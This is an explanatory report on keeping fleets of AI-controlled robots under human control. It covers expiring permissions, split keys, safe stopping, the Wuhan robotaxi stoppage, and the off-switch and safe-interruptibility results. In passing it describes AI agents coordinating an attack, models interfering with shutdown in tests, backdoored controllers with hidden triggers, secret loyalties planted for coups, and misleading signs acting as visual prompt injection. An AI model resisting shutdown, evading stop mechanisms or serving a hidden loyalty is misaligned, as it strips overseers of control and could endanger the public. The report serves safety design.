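A robot can't run a model that doesn't fit in its memory. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, while one with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000. A robot with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold the smaller model but not the larger one. Vermeer and colleagues think a robot is probably less useful to an attacker who has a large AGI model if the robot can't run such a model.

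This limit may weaken with time. If engineers halved the memory needed for a given ability every year, the abilities of the 2,000-gigabyte model would fit into 16 gigabytes after seven years, without any change to the robot. The limit also conflicts with restricting the robot's radio, because a robot with a small computer may need a remote server to run its model, and a robot without a network link has to carry the whole model on board. Designers can impose both limits only if they accept a robot that does simpler work.

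Vermeer and colleagues would accept that for some uses. One of their example policies bans AGI from the controllers of mobile robots and replaces it with narrow AI specialised in navigation and particular tasks. This policy still allows an AGI to produce the narrow controller, but another forbids AGI from building or downloading robot controllers without direct human authorisation and supervision.

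That allowance weakens the protection. A person who authorises a controller made by an AGI has to judge a learned model whose behaviour is hard to inspect, and the experiments with hidden triggers show that a model can perform normally in tests and still be unsafe. An AGI on a server could also tell each robot where to walk and what to pick up, so robots with only narrow controllers could still carry out its plan.

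The ban would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors have no simple measurement that separates a narrow controller from a general one, and makers of humanoids want controllers that can handle many tasks. A limit on memory or a fixed list of permitted actions would be cruder but easier to check, because inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a model counts as AGI.

### One hundred groups of one hundred

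An operator could divide the imaginary fleet into 100 groups of 100 robots, each with its own network and its own secret key for commands. A thief who stole one key would control 1% of the fleet instead of all of it.

Division doesn't reduce the average number of robots that thieves control. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. With one key for the whole fleet, the operator loses an average of 1% of 10,000 robots, or 100, per year. With 100 keys, an average of one key is stolen per year, which also gives the thief 100 robots. The difference is in how the losses occur:

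| | One key | 100 separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots lost per year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of losing at least one robot in a year | 1% | 63% |
| Chance of losing at least half the fleet in a year | 1% | less than 1 in 10^70 |

The operator trades a small risk of disaster for frequent smaller incidents. That is usually a good trade, because police could deal with 100 robots more easily than with 10,000. But 100 robots could still block 25 doorways. The figures also hold only if thefts are independent. If the operator keeps all the keys on one server, a single break-in could expose every group.

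A flaw in the shared software would still affect all 10,000 robots, because separate keys don't change the code that checks them. If robots from different groups work side by side, separate networks also might not stop an attack that passes directly between nearby robots, as the Unitree attacks could.

Isolation can also reduce safety. Robots in the same corridor may need to share their positions to avoid collisions, and the permits that keep exits clear work only if every group uses them. A link between groups could be limited to two 16-bit coordinates per message. That leaves no room for software, but a hijacked robot could still send false positions. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which false messages of this kind disrupted collision avoidance.

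### What variety would add

The operator could limit the effect of software flaws by buying 2,500 robots from each of four makers. If the makers' software had nothing in common, a flaw in one maker's software would affect at most a quarter of the fleet. However, different brands or body shapes don't guarantee independent software. Unitree's dogs and humanoids look different but shared a flaw, and separate companies may use the same open-source code or train their controllers from the same base model.

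Variety would also be expensive. Using four controllers would mean testing and repairing each one, stocking four sets of spare parts, and checking all six pairings for the kind of miscoordination that occurred between driving models with different conventions. The fleet would also have more code in total, and so probably more flaws, although each flaw would affect fewer robots.

Varying the safety controllers would be cheaper, because they are small. Each robot could have two from different makers, and either could cut power to the motors. The two would rarely fail together unless they shared a cause of failure, such as a common sensor. Unnecessary stops would roughly double, since a false alarm from either controller would stop the robot.

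### Robots that can see each other

Cutting every radio link would not fully separate robots that work in the same place. The simulated robots that formed a ring coordinated by sight alone. Humanoids can also affect each other through the objects they move. If one robot stacks boxes in a corridor, others have to take a different route and may crowd together there without any communication.

Robots could also send messages visually. Suppose a robot raises or lowers an arm once a second, and each position stands for one bit. At that rate, the robot would need about 3,500 years to transmit a 14-gigabyte model. But it would need only ten seconds to signal a choice among 1,024 plans that the robots already had. Isolation can therefore prevent robots from copying large programs to each other and still fail to stop them from acting together. A robot with a screen could send data much faster.

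Cameras can also let in instructions from outsiders. Gong and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers placed misleading signs in a scene and the robot's model treated the text as instructions. These attacks work only with certain sign positions and camera angles. Still, a robot that can write or carry a sign could influence others whose radios are off.

There is no evidence yet that commercial robots secretly signal to each other in this way. But the isolation OpenAI intended for software agents failed to prevent the coordination that led to the Hugging Face attack. The surest way to separate robots is with walls or distance, which is practical for groups in different warehouses but not for robots that share a street.

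### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, so it would apply to most civilian humanoids. It excludes road vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules, certified aviation products, medical devices and products developed exclusively for defence or national security. Many driverless cars and purpose-built military robots therefore fall outside it.

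Most of the EU Cyber Resilience Act's requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must then assess security risks, design products accordingly and provide security updates throughout a support period, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They must also fix vulnerabilities "without delay", as quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). A maker that sent technicians to every site to install updates might struggle to meet this requirement. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

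Reporting duties began earlier, on September 11, 2026. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe security incident has occurred, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A flaw that researchers find in good faith doesn't trigger this duty by itself, so the 2025 Unitree disclosure probably would not have required a report unless someone had used the flaw in an attack. The duty to fix vulnerabilities would have mattered more, since the researchers waited four months before going public.

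Robots sold before December 11, 2027 are subject only to the reporting duties unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. A change to a product's intended purpose can count as a substantial modification, so an update that turned a fleet of warehouse robots into security guards might bring it under the full law. A fleet that kept its old purpose could remain exempt from the rest of the law for years.

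Manufacturers can assess their own compliance if the Act doesn't list their product as important or critical. After the Therac-25 accidents, a medical physicist quoted by Leveson and Turner proposed a stricter check, in which an independent panel would analyse the safety of each new type of machine before anyone used it. Because the Act is a cybersecurity law, it mainly addresses hijacking and doesn't require a separate safety controller that cuts the motors. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, but these duties now start on August 2, 2028, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

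## Can a whole fleet be shut down, and is stopping safe?

A safety controller can cut the power to one robot's motors. To shut down a fleet, somebody has to make thousands of safety controllers do this at about the same time, including those on robots that are out of radio range. The robots also have to stop somewhere harmless, because a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway can kill someone.

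### Stop signals and expiring permissions

A stop signal, which tells robots to shut down, works only if the robots receive and obey it. Suppose the operator of the imaginary fleet broadcasts a stop signal that reaches 99.9% of the robots. The other 10 keep moving. If they missed it by chance, a second broadcast would almost certainly reach them. But a robot in a basement or with a broken receiver would probably miss every broadcast.

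An expiring permission is authority to operate that lapses unless the operator renews it. Many trains use the same idea: the brakes come on if the driver stops pressing a pedal or button at regular intervals. In a robot, it could work like this:

1. A server sends the robot a permission that is valid for ten minutes.
2. The safety controller checks that the permission is genuine and resets a timer.
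3. The server sends a new permission before the timer runs out.
4. If no new permission arrives in time, the safety controller stops the robot.

The robot stops when renewals stop arriving, so the operator doesn't have to send it a stop signal. A robot in a basement that can't receive a stop signal can't receive renewals either, so it stops when its timer runs out. The timer has to run on the safety controller's own clock, because otherwise a hijacked main computer could set the time back.

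The disadvantages are delay and needless stops. After its last renewal, a robot moving at 2 metres per second can travel up to 2 × 600 = 1,200 metres before its ten-minute permission expires. The whole fleet needs 1.44 million renewals a day, so if one in 100,000 fails, about 14 robots a day stop needlessly. A shorter permission reduces the distance but causes more needless stops.

| Length of permission | Farthest a robot can go after its last renewal | Needless stops per day |
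|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 m | 144 |
| 10 minutes | 1.2 km | 14 |
| 1 hour | 7.2 km | 2 |

The operator can avoid most needless stops by renewing a ten-minute permission every five minutes, so a robot stops only if two renewals in a row fail. If failures were independent, this would happen somewhere in the fleet less than once in nine years. In practice, a robot that has just missed one renewal is more likely to miss the next.

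The two methods work well together. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, a stop signal could halt 9,990 within seconds, and the permissions of the other 10 would run out within ten minutes. Industrial machines with wireless controls already combine the two methods to some extent. The international standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, generally requires these machines to stop when they receive a stop command and also when they have received no valid signal for a set time.

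Permissions can also cover only certain places. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after one drove through a construction site and another came very close to a highway patrol officer. Waymo then withdrew its cars from freeways across the country, according to KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). If each permission listed the roads a car could use, an operator could let the permission for freeways lapse while the cars kept working in cities.

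Neither method helps until somebody notices the danger, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been organising for days before anyone locked them out. A server that renews permissions automatically would keep a dangerous fleet running in the meantime. A person who had to approve every renewal for the fleet would face 144 approvals a day and would probably soon approve them out of habit.

### Jamming, forgery and lost contact

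A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out other radio signals. It can keep a fleet running by blocking stop signals, or halt a fleet that relies on expiring permissions by blocking their renewal. The owner of a warehouse might accept the risk of losing a day's work, but an army would see a serious weakness, since an enemy could disable its robots by jamming alone. The Ukrainian quadcopters reflect the opposite choice, because they can attack even after jamming cuts their radio link.

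An army could use permissions that last as long as a mission, which would survive most jamming but limit the robots much less. For the imaginary fleet, a two-hour permission would add almost nothing to the limit that the two-hour battery already sets.

Anyone who can forge renewals can keep robots running after their operator tries to stop them. Digital signatures prevent most forgery, as they do for software updates, but they don't stop an intruder from recording a genuine renewal and resending it later. Each renewal therefore has to include the robot's serial number and an expiry time. An intruder who takes over the server that issues renewals can produce genuine ones, and so can an AI controller that runs on it. The renewals should therefore come from a separate machine that the controller can't reach, and it is important who has custody of that machine.

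Forged stop signals are less dangerous but could still cause chaos. A person standing next to a robot should be able to press a stop button without a password, since a prankster could stop only one robot that way. A stop signal for the whole fleet needs a digital signature because a forged signal would stop all 10,000 robots.

Robots also lose contact in ordinary use, when they enter lifts, tunnels and basements. An operator can plan for this by giving a robot a 20-minute permission before it spends 15 minutes underground. A server failure is harder to plan for because it affects every robot. With ten-minute permissions and evenly spread renewals, about 1,000 robots would stop each minute until the whole fleet had stopped. A backup server would make this less likely, but it would also give intruders a second machine to attack.

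### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said the failure had affected at least 100 cars. A later article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100. Some cars stopped on the city's ring roads, where other vehicles hit several of them from behind. Police reported no injuries.

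One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that his journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, he received an automated voice message attributing the problem to a "network issue". Lu could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

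One other passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee in seconds and then left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed it repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Police blamed a "system failure", but accounts of what failed differ. 凤凰网科技 says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily thought something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major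 traffic delays* (2026) thought the cause could be either a communication problem or a flaw in the system's algorithms.

The number of stalled cars doesn't show whether Baidu's servers failed completely or partially. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Singh in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. A complete failure might have stopped more than a tenth of them, unless most were parked or the count of stalled cars was incomplete. A partial failure could also explain the number. Baidu still had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily.

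The consequences lasted much longer than the stoppage. Customer service told Wang that the Wuhan service had resumed, but later reports agree that Baidu suspended it across the city from April 1. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that China also stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, so companies couldn't add robotaxis, start pilot projects or expand to other cities. Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

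Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers. By early August, passengers could hail them in three districts outside the busiest parts of the city, although FintecDaily found that users in one district waited a long time with no car available.

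If lost contact did cause the stoppage, the cars did roughly what an expiring permission would have made them do, which left them stopped in traffic. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could at least still reach its cars and tell them to park.

China has since published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. It includes rules on when and how a car must use a minimum-risk strategy, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). The version that drafters completed in June required cars to cope on their own when communication is unstable or remote help fails, 凤凰网科技 reports. That rule addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan better than a more reliable network would, because every network fails sometimes.

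### Where a robot should stop

A safe state is one in which a robot endangers nobody, such as parked, landed or seated, and a robot should enter it when it stops. Which state is safe depends on the machine and its surroundings, and cutting the power doesn't always put the robot in that state.

| Machine | Safe state | What may happen if the motors lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled warehouse robot | standing clear of exits | it brakes and stands where it is |
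| Driverless car | parked off the carriageway | it stops in a traffic lane |
| Humanoid | seated or lying down, away from people | it falls over |
| Drone with rotors | landed | it drops out of the sky |

Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot that has to shut down should give first priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding critical infrastructure, and then to reaching a safe shutdown area to await repair. A robot that wanders into a crowded square could stand still until its path is clear. A drone needs somewhere to land or, failing that, somewhere to crash without killing anyone or destroying critical infrastructure. The transmitters that warn robots to keep away from a place could also tell them where they can safely shut down.

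This order is sensible, but the robot needs working sensors and reliable software to follow it. A robot with broken cameras can't avoid people, and hijacked software may not steer it away from them. The safety controller could therefore give the robot a limited time to reach a safe place and then stop it wherever it is. If the limit were one minute and the robot's speed were capped at half a metre per second, it could travel at most 30 metres.

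Remote help is often too slow for fast machines. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor at The Verge, told KJZZ that communication delays become a big issue at 70 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels 31 metres a second, so it has to pull over by itself.

A shutdown area that suits one robot may not suit the whole fleet. If each seated humanoid takes up one square metre, 10,000 of them need more space than a football pitch. If they enter through one gate at one robot per second, the last will get in after 2 hours and 47 minutes, longer than a full battery lasts in use. With 100 separate areas for 100 robots each, each with its own gate, they could all be inside within two minutes of reaching the gates. Operators therefore have to choose the areas and assign robots to them in advance.

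### Robots that fall when the power goes

A walking humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if it loses power. The centre of mass of a 70 kg robot might drop by 0.8 metres, which releases 70 × 9.8 × 0.8 = 549 joules, about four times the robot's kinetic energy at top speed. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled stiffly like a pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. An emergency stop that cuts power could therefore hurt a nearby child more than the collision it prevented.

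IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest and then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on. The standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, allows only categories 0 and 1, so an emergency stop always ends with the power to the motors cut.

This works well for a machine bolted to the floor. A humanoid can use a category 1 stop if it has time to sit down before the power goes, but on a staircase it may have nowhere to sit. Keeping the robot balanced with the power on, a category 2 stop, might then be safer. The International Organization for Standardization has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively on legs or wheels. It was still a draft in 2025.

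Sitting down safely also depends on software. If the safety controller allows three seconds for it, a hijacked robot could cover 6 metres in that time. A separate program that can only lower the robot to the ground would be safer because engineers could test it much more thoroughly than the main controller. It would still be more complicated than a switch because it would have to keep the robot balanced on the way down. Designers can also fit dampers to the joints so that a robot that loses all power sinks slowly instead of collapsing.

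Drones have the same problem at greater heights. A drone that loses power 50 metres up hits the ground about three seconds later at up to 31 metres per second. A controlled descent at 2 metres per second takes 25 seconds, so the drone needs enough charge left to complete it. When a drone's permission expires, the timer should start a landing instead of cutting the motors.

Emergency-stop standards deal mainly with a person who sees a dangerous machine and presses a button on or near it. Each of the 10,000 robots in the imaginary fleet could have such a button, but at ten seconds per robot, one person would need almost 28 hours to press them all. Under ISO 13850, releasing the button must not restart the machine by itself. This matters for a fleet too, because if all the robots stood up as soon as the network returned, they could be as dangerous as the original fault. An operator could restart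 them in small groups, as Waymo did when it returned its parked cars to their depots in waves.

### Withdrawing power, network and spare parts

A fleet depends on outside supplies, so people can also stop it slowly by withdrawing them. If somebody switches off the chargers, no robot in the imaginary fleet can walk for more than another two hours. If their charge levels are evenly spread, half the robots will run out of power within one hour. This requires neither a radio signal nor the controller's cooperation.

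But two hours is long enough to walk up to 14.4 km. A robot standing guard at a door uses less power than one that walks. If it uses a fifth as much, a full battery lasts ten hours. Robots with hands can also look for electricity elsewhere, and a 2-kilowatt wall socket can recharge a one-kilowatt-hour battery in half an hour. Makers could build robots that accept power only from authorised chargers, but a person who wanted to misuse the fleet could swap the batteries. Many driverless cars can travel hundreds of kilometres on one charge, so cutting off electricity would take much longer to stop them.

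Switching off the network stops robots whose controllers run on remote servers, unless they have a backup controller on board. Robots that carry their whole model keep working, and the operator can no longer send them a stop signal or see where they are. An operator who plans to use this method should therefore also give the robots permissions that expire.

Withdrawing spare parts takes far longer to stop a fleet. If one working robot in 1,000 breaks down each day and nobody can repair it, half the fleet will still be working after 693 days. The owner could keep the fleet going longer by taking parts from broken robots. An embargo on parts could wear down a hostile army's fleet over several years, but it would be too slow to help in an emergency.

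### The law on mines that disable themselves

Governments have already agreed on rules requiring some weapons to stop working without a signal from anyone. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of an international treaty on conventional weapons, covers anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. It requires at least 90% of activated mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that permanently disables it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

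If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain unexploded after 30 days and up to 10 could still work after 120. Ten robots would also keep moving if a stop signal reached 99.9% of the imaginary fleet. The treaty defines the backup as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the mine needs, such as a battery. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in no more than 1% of the mines that don't destroy themselves to meet the 120-day limit, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

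A similar rule for robots might require that no more than one in 1,000 still be moving ten minutes after its last renewal. Inspectors could test this without predicting what the robots would do, by switching off the renewal server, waiting ten minutes and counting the robots still moving. About 3,000 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. But the trials would have to cover different robots and conditions, and they would not test how well the timer resists deliberate tampering.

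The treaty also exempts hand-placed anti-personnel mines from having to disable themselves if they are in a marked area that soldiers monitor and protect with a fence or other barrier. Rules for robots could make a similar exception for closed warehouses and be stricter on public streets. For scattered mines that target vehicles, the treaty sets no maximum failure rate and requires self-disabling mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

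The comparison has limits because mines are much simpler than robots. Nobody needs a mine to work again after its battery runs out, whereas a robot's owner wants to recharge it every two hours. A mine also has no controller that might try to extend its own working life. Many governments decided that even mines that disable themselves were not safe enough, and most of the world's states joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. The 1996 rules show that governments can agree on a maximum failure rate for automatic shutdown, but not that such a rule will satisfy people who object to the weapon itself.

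### When would a controller accept shutdown?

A safety controller that can cut the motors doesn't need the main controller's cooperation. But a main controller that resists shutdown could interfere earlier, for instance by keeping its robots away from people who might press the button. *The shutdown problem* points out that software agents could also resist by copying themselves to new servers. In artificial tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A controller with no reason to resist would therefore be safer.

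*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to work out when a robot would accept shutdown. The robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which is negative if the action would do harm. Switching off has a value of 0. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

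If the robot acts at once, it expects to achieve E[U], the average of the values it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If it waits and the person judges correctly, the person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. The robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad.

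Suppose a robot is about to move a crate and estimates a 60% chance that this is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person prevents the bad outcome. Waiting is worth less if the person sometimes decides wrongly. In this example, the robot should wait only if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time, which is how often the robot expects to be wrong itself.

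| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

As a robot becomes more confident, it has less reason to accept correction, even if its confidence is mistaken. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that a programmer's error in describing the robot's possible goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The game also assumes that the robot wants what the person wants. An AI with its own aims would have no such reason to wait. The result can therefore guide the design of a cooperative controller, but it offers no protection against a hostile one. Today's learned controllers also may not weigh their options in this way.

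In a large fleet, the delay can outweigh the benefit of waiting for approval. When all 10,000 robots ask at once, the average wait for one of the 20 supervisors is more than eight hours. If each hour of delay subtracts one point, the robot with the crate loses over 8 points by waiting and gains only 4, so it would act without waiting. Supervisors in a hurry also make more mistakes.

Switching off one robot may not end its task either, since agents that each accept shutdown can still be impossible to correct as a group. An operator could address this by issuing permissions for tasks as well as for robots. If someone stopped a robot mid-task, the permission for that task would lapse, and no other robot could take it over.

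### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns from experience could come to avoid the off-switch without any plan to resist. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a short route and 6 for a long one, but a guard on the short route stops it half the time, in which case it earns nothing. The short route then earns an average of 5 points, so the robot learns to take the long one and avoid the guard, who may have had a good reason to stop it.

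Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning methods that avoid this effect, so that a robot learns the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, can do this. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the robot will take the best available action next, even if a person makes it do something else. In the example, it would still value the short route at 10 points, provided the robot's software treats the guard's intervention as a forced action and not as part of the route. The robot also has to explore enough to learn, so people must not interrupt it every time.

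In a fleet, a robot's learning has to be unaffected by other robots' interruptions as well as its own. If a guard stops a robot in a doorway, the robots behind it have to wait too, and they may learn to avoid that doorway or to push past any robot that slows down. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that prevent this problem when the robots take each other's actions into account as they learn, but the same conditions don't suffice when each robot learns independently. Independent learners can still avoid the problem if they detect interruptions and leave the affected experiences out of their learning, but a robot that has lost radio contact might not know that somebody has stopped the one in front.

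Robots that run a fixed model don't learn from interruptions while they work. But their maker may train the next version on the fleet's records. If those records count an interrupted delivery as a failure, the new model could learn to avoid interruption, and a single update would spread that behavior to all 10,000 robots. The maker can reduce this risk by removing interrupted deliveries from the records before training.

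## Who should be able to command the robots, and who should be able to stop them?

A fleet that obeys perfectly is only as safe as the person who commands it, and a stop command has a similar weakness. If every robot in a country obeyed the same stop command, whoever captured it could disarm the army and halt deliveries. Vermeer and colleagues point out that people trained to repair infrastructure may be scarce once robots do much of that work. A country that depended on its fleet might therefore struggle to do the robots' work by hand while they were stopped.

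### Why coups need soldiers

Someone trying to seize power needs soldiers to occupy the parliament and officials to carry out the new orders, so the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that AI could remove this check, because a leader with robots and AI staff needs far fewer willing people.

Soldiers' reluctance to follow orders can check a leader's power, as it helped to do in South Korea. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it said the vote had been possible partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots would not have hesitated, and a few at each door could have kept the lawmakers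 out.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways to get such a force. A head of state could openly demand that military robots obey him alone. An insider at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later installs, and the model could pass that loyalty on to the successors it helps build. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. The force need not be large, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. A battalion has at most about 1,000 soldiers, so the imaginary fleet is the size of ten battalions.

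Their remedies include forbidding AI systems to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the most capable models. They also want military AI to follow the law rather than its commander when the two conflict, and they want to prevent any small group from controlling a large share of the robots.

In peacetime, generals and legislators would plausibly notice and block a plan to make the army loyal to one person. They are less likely to do so in an arms race, when they might accept robots faster than anyone could inspect them, and they can't notice a loyalty that nobody can see. The remedies also carry risks, because each additional group with access to a powerful model might misuse it or let thieves copy it.

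A human coup using robots could make a later AI takeover easier. A leader who had replaced his soldiers would have to trust the robots, with few people left to keep them in check. This matters even to people who worry mainly about AI seizing power for itself, who might regard a human coup as the lesser danger because it would at least show that the AI obeyed somebody.

### Three keys out of five

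Under split authority, a command takes effect only if a set number of separate key holders approve it. Suppose five people hold keys to the imaginary fleet, and each robot's safety controller accepts a command only with valid digital signatures from at least three of them. Thieves who steal two keys can't command the fleet. But if three holders lose their keys, the other two can't command it either.

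Suppose also that thieves have a 1% chance of stealing any given key within a year, and that each holder has a 1% chance of losing theirs. If these events are independent, the required number of keys determines which danger is greater:

| Keys needed to command | Chance per year that thieves can command the fleet | Chance per year that lost keys disable it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
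| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

Holders can also share one secret code, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, a secret of 7 can be hidden in the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x², as the value of y when x = 0. Each holder receives a different point on the curve, such as (1, 12), (2, 21) or (3, 34). Any three points determine the curve, and therefore the secret. These three give 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two points fit infinitely many such curves, one for every possible secret. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two points reveal nothing about the secret. Unlike separate signatures, this method puts the whole secret on one machine whenever three holders combine their points, and an intruder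 there could copy it.

The probabilities in the table assume the holders are independent, which is hard to arrange when one person can dismiss them. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. A commander who can replace key holders until three agree effectively holds all the keys. If no institution could choose more than two holders, none could command the fleet through its own appointees alone.

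### One key to stop, three to arm

Stopping a fleet can require fewer keys than arming it. A needless stop in a warehouse wastes a few hours' work, whereas a wrongful order to armed robots can kill people. This is a reason to let any one of the five key holders stop the fleet, but to require three to arm or restart it.

The drawback is that a thief needs only one key to stop the robots. With the same 1% risk per key, the chance of this is 4.9% a year, about 5,000 times the chance that thieves can arm the fleet. An honest key holder could also turn dishonest. He might halt a delivery fleet to extort its owner, or halt the robots guarding a capital just before his allies attacked it. A few hundred armed people and one stop key might be enough for such an attack.

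Time limits would reduce the damage a dishonest key holder could do by stopping the robots. One key might stop the fleet for an hour, two keys for a day, and three until the holders agreed to restart it. If each holder could use the one-hour stop once a day, a single dishonest holder could stop the fleet for at most an hour a day, though that is still long enough for attackers to storm a building. A stop could also be limited to one city, or to one group of robots if the groups have separate keys.

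Another arrangement is to give the robots permission to operate that expires unless it is renewed. If each renewal needs signatures from three of five keyholders, any three can stop the fleet by declining to sign. A legislature could hold such keys over a military fleet, so that the robots worked past a certain date only with its consent. The US Constitution similarly bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Armed forces would probably accept expiring permissions more readily than a stop command that needs only one key, because an enemy might capture that key during a battle.

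### Locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have had to make similar choices about nuclear weapons. Members of the US Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by only one American sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. These are coded locks built into the weapons so that no one, including a thief, can arm them without the code. Designers place the lock where an attempt to bypass it would probably ruin the weapon.

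If a weapon's lock has a four-digit code, there are 10,000 combinations, and a thief who takes ten seconds per guess could try them all in 28 hours. Later locks have longer codes and shut down after a few wrong guesses. But the shutdown lets a saboteur disable the weapon by guessing wrongly on purpose, much as one stolen stop key could halt a fleet of robots.

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver discusses the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when its rightful commander orders it to, and never otherwise. Locks help prevent use without that order, but a lost code can leave a weapon unusable when the order comes. Officers whose job was to retaliate after a surprise attack had reason to care more about whether the weapons would work when ordered.

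Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, so that no crew would lack the code. The Air Force denies ever using that code. If Blair is right, Washington relied for years on a lock that did almost nothing, because the people who had to use it considered it a threat to their mission. Designers of robot safeguards should expect commanders to undermine them in the same way if they fear that a missing key will make them lose a battle.

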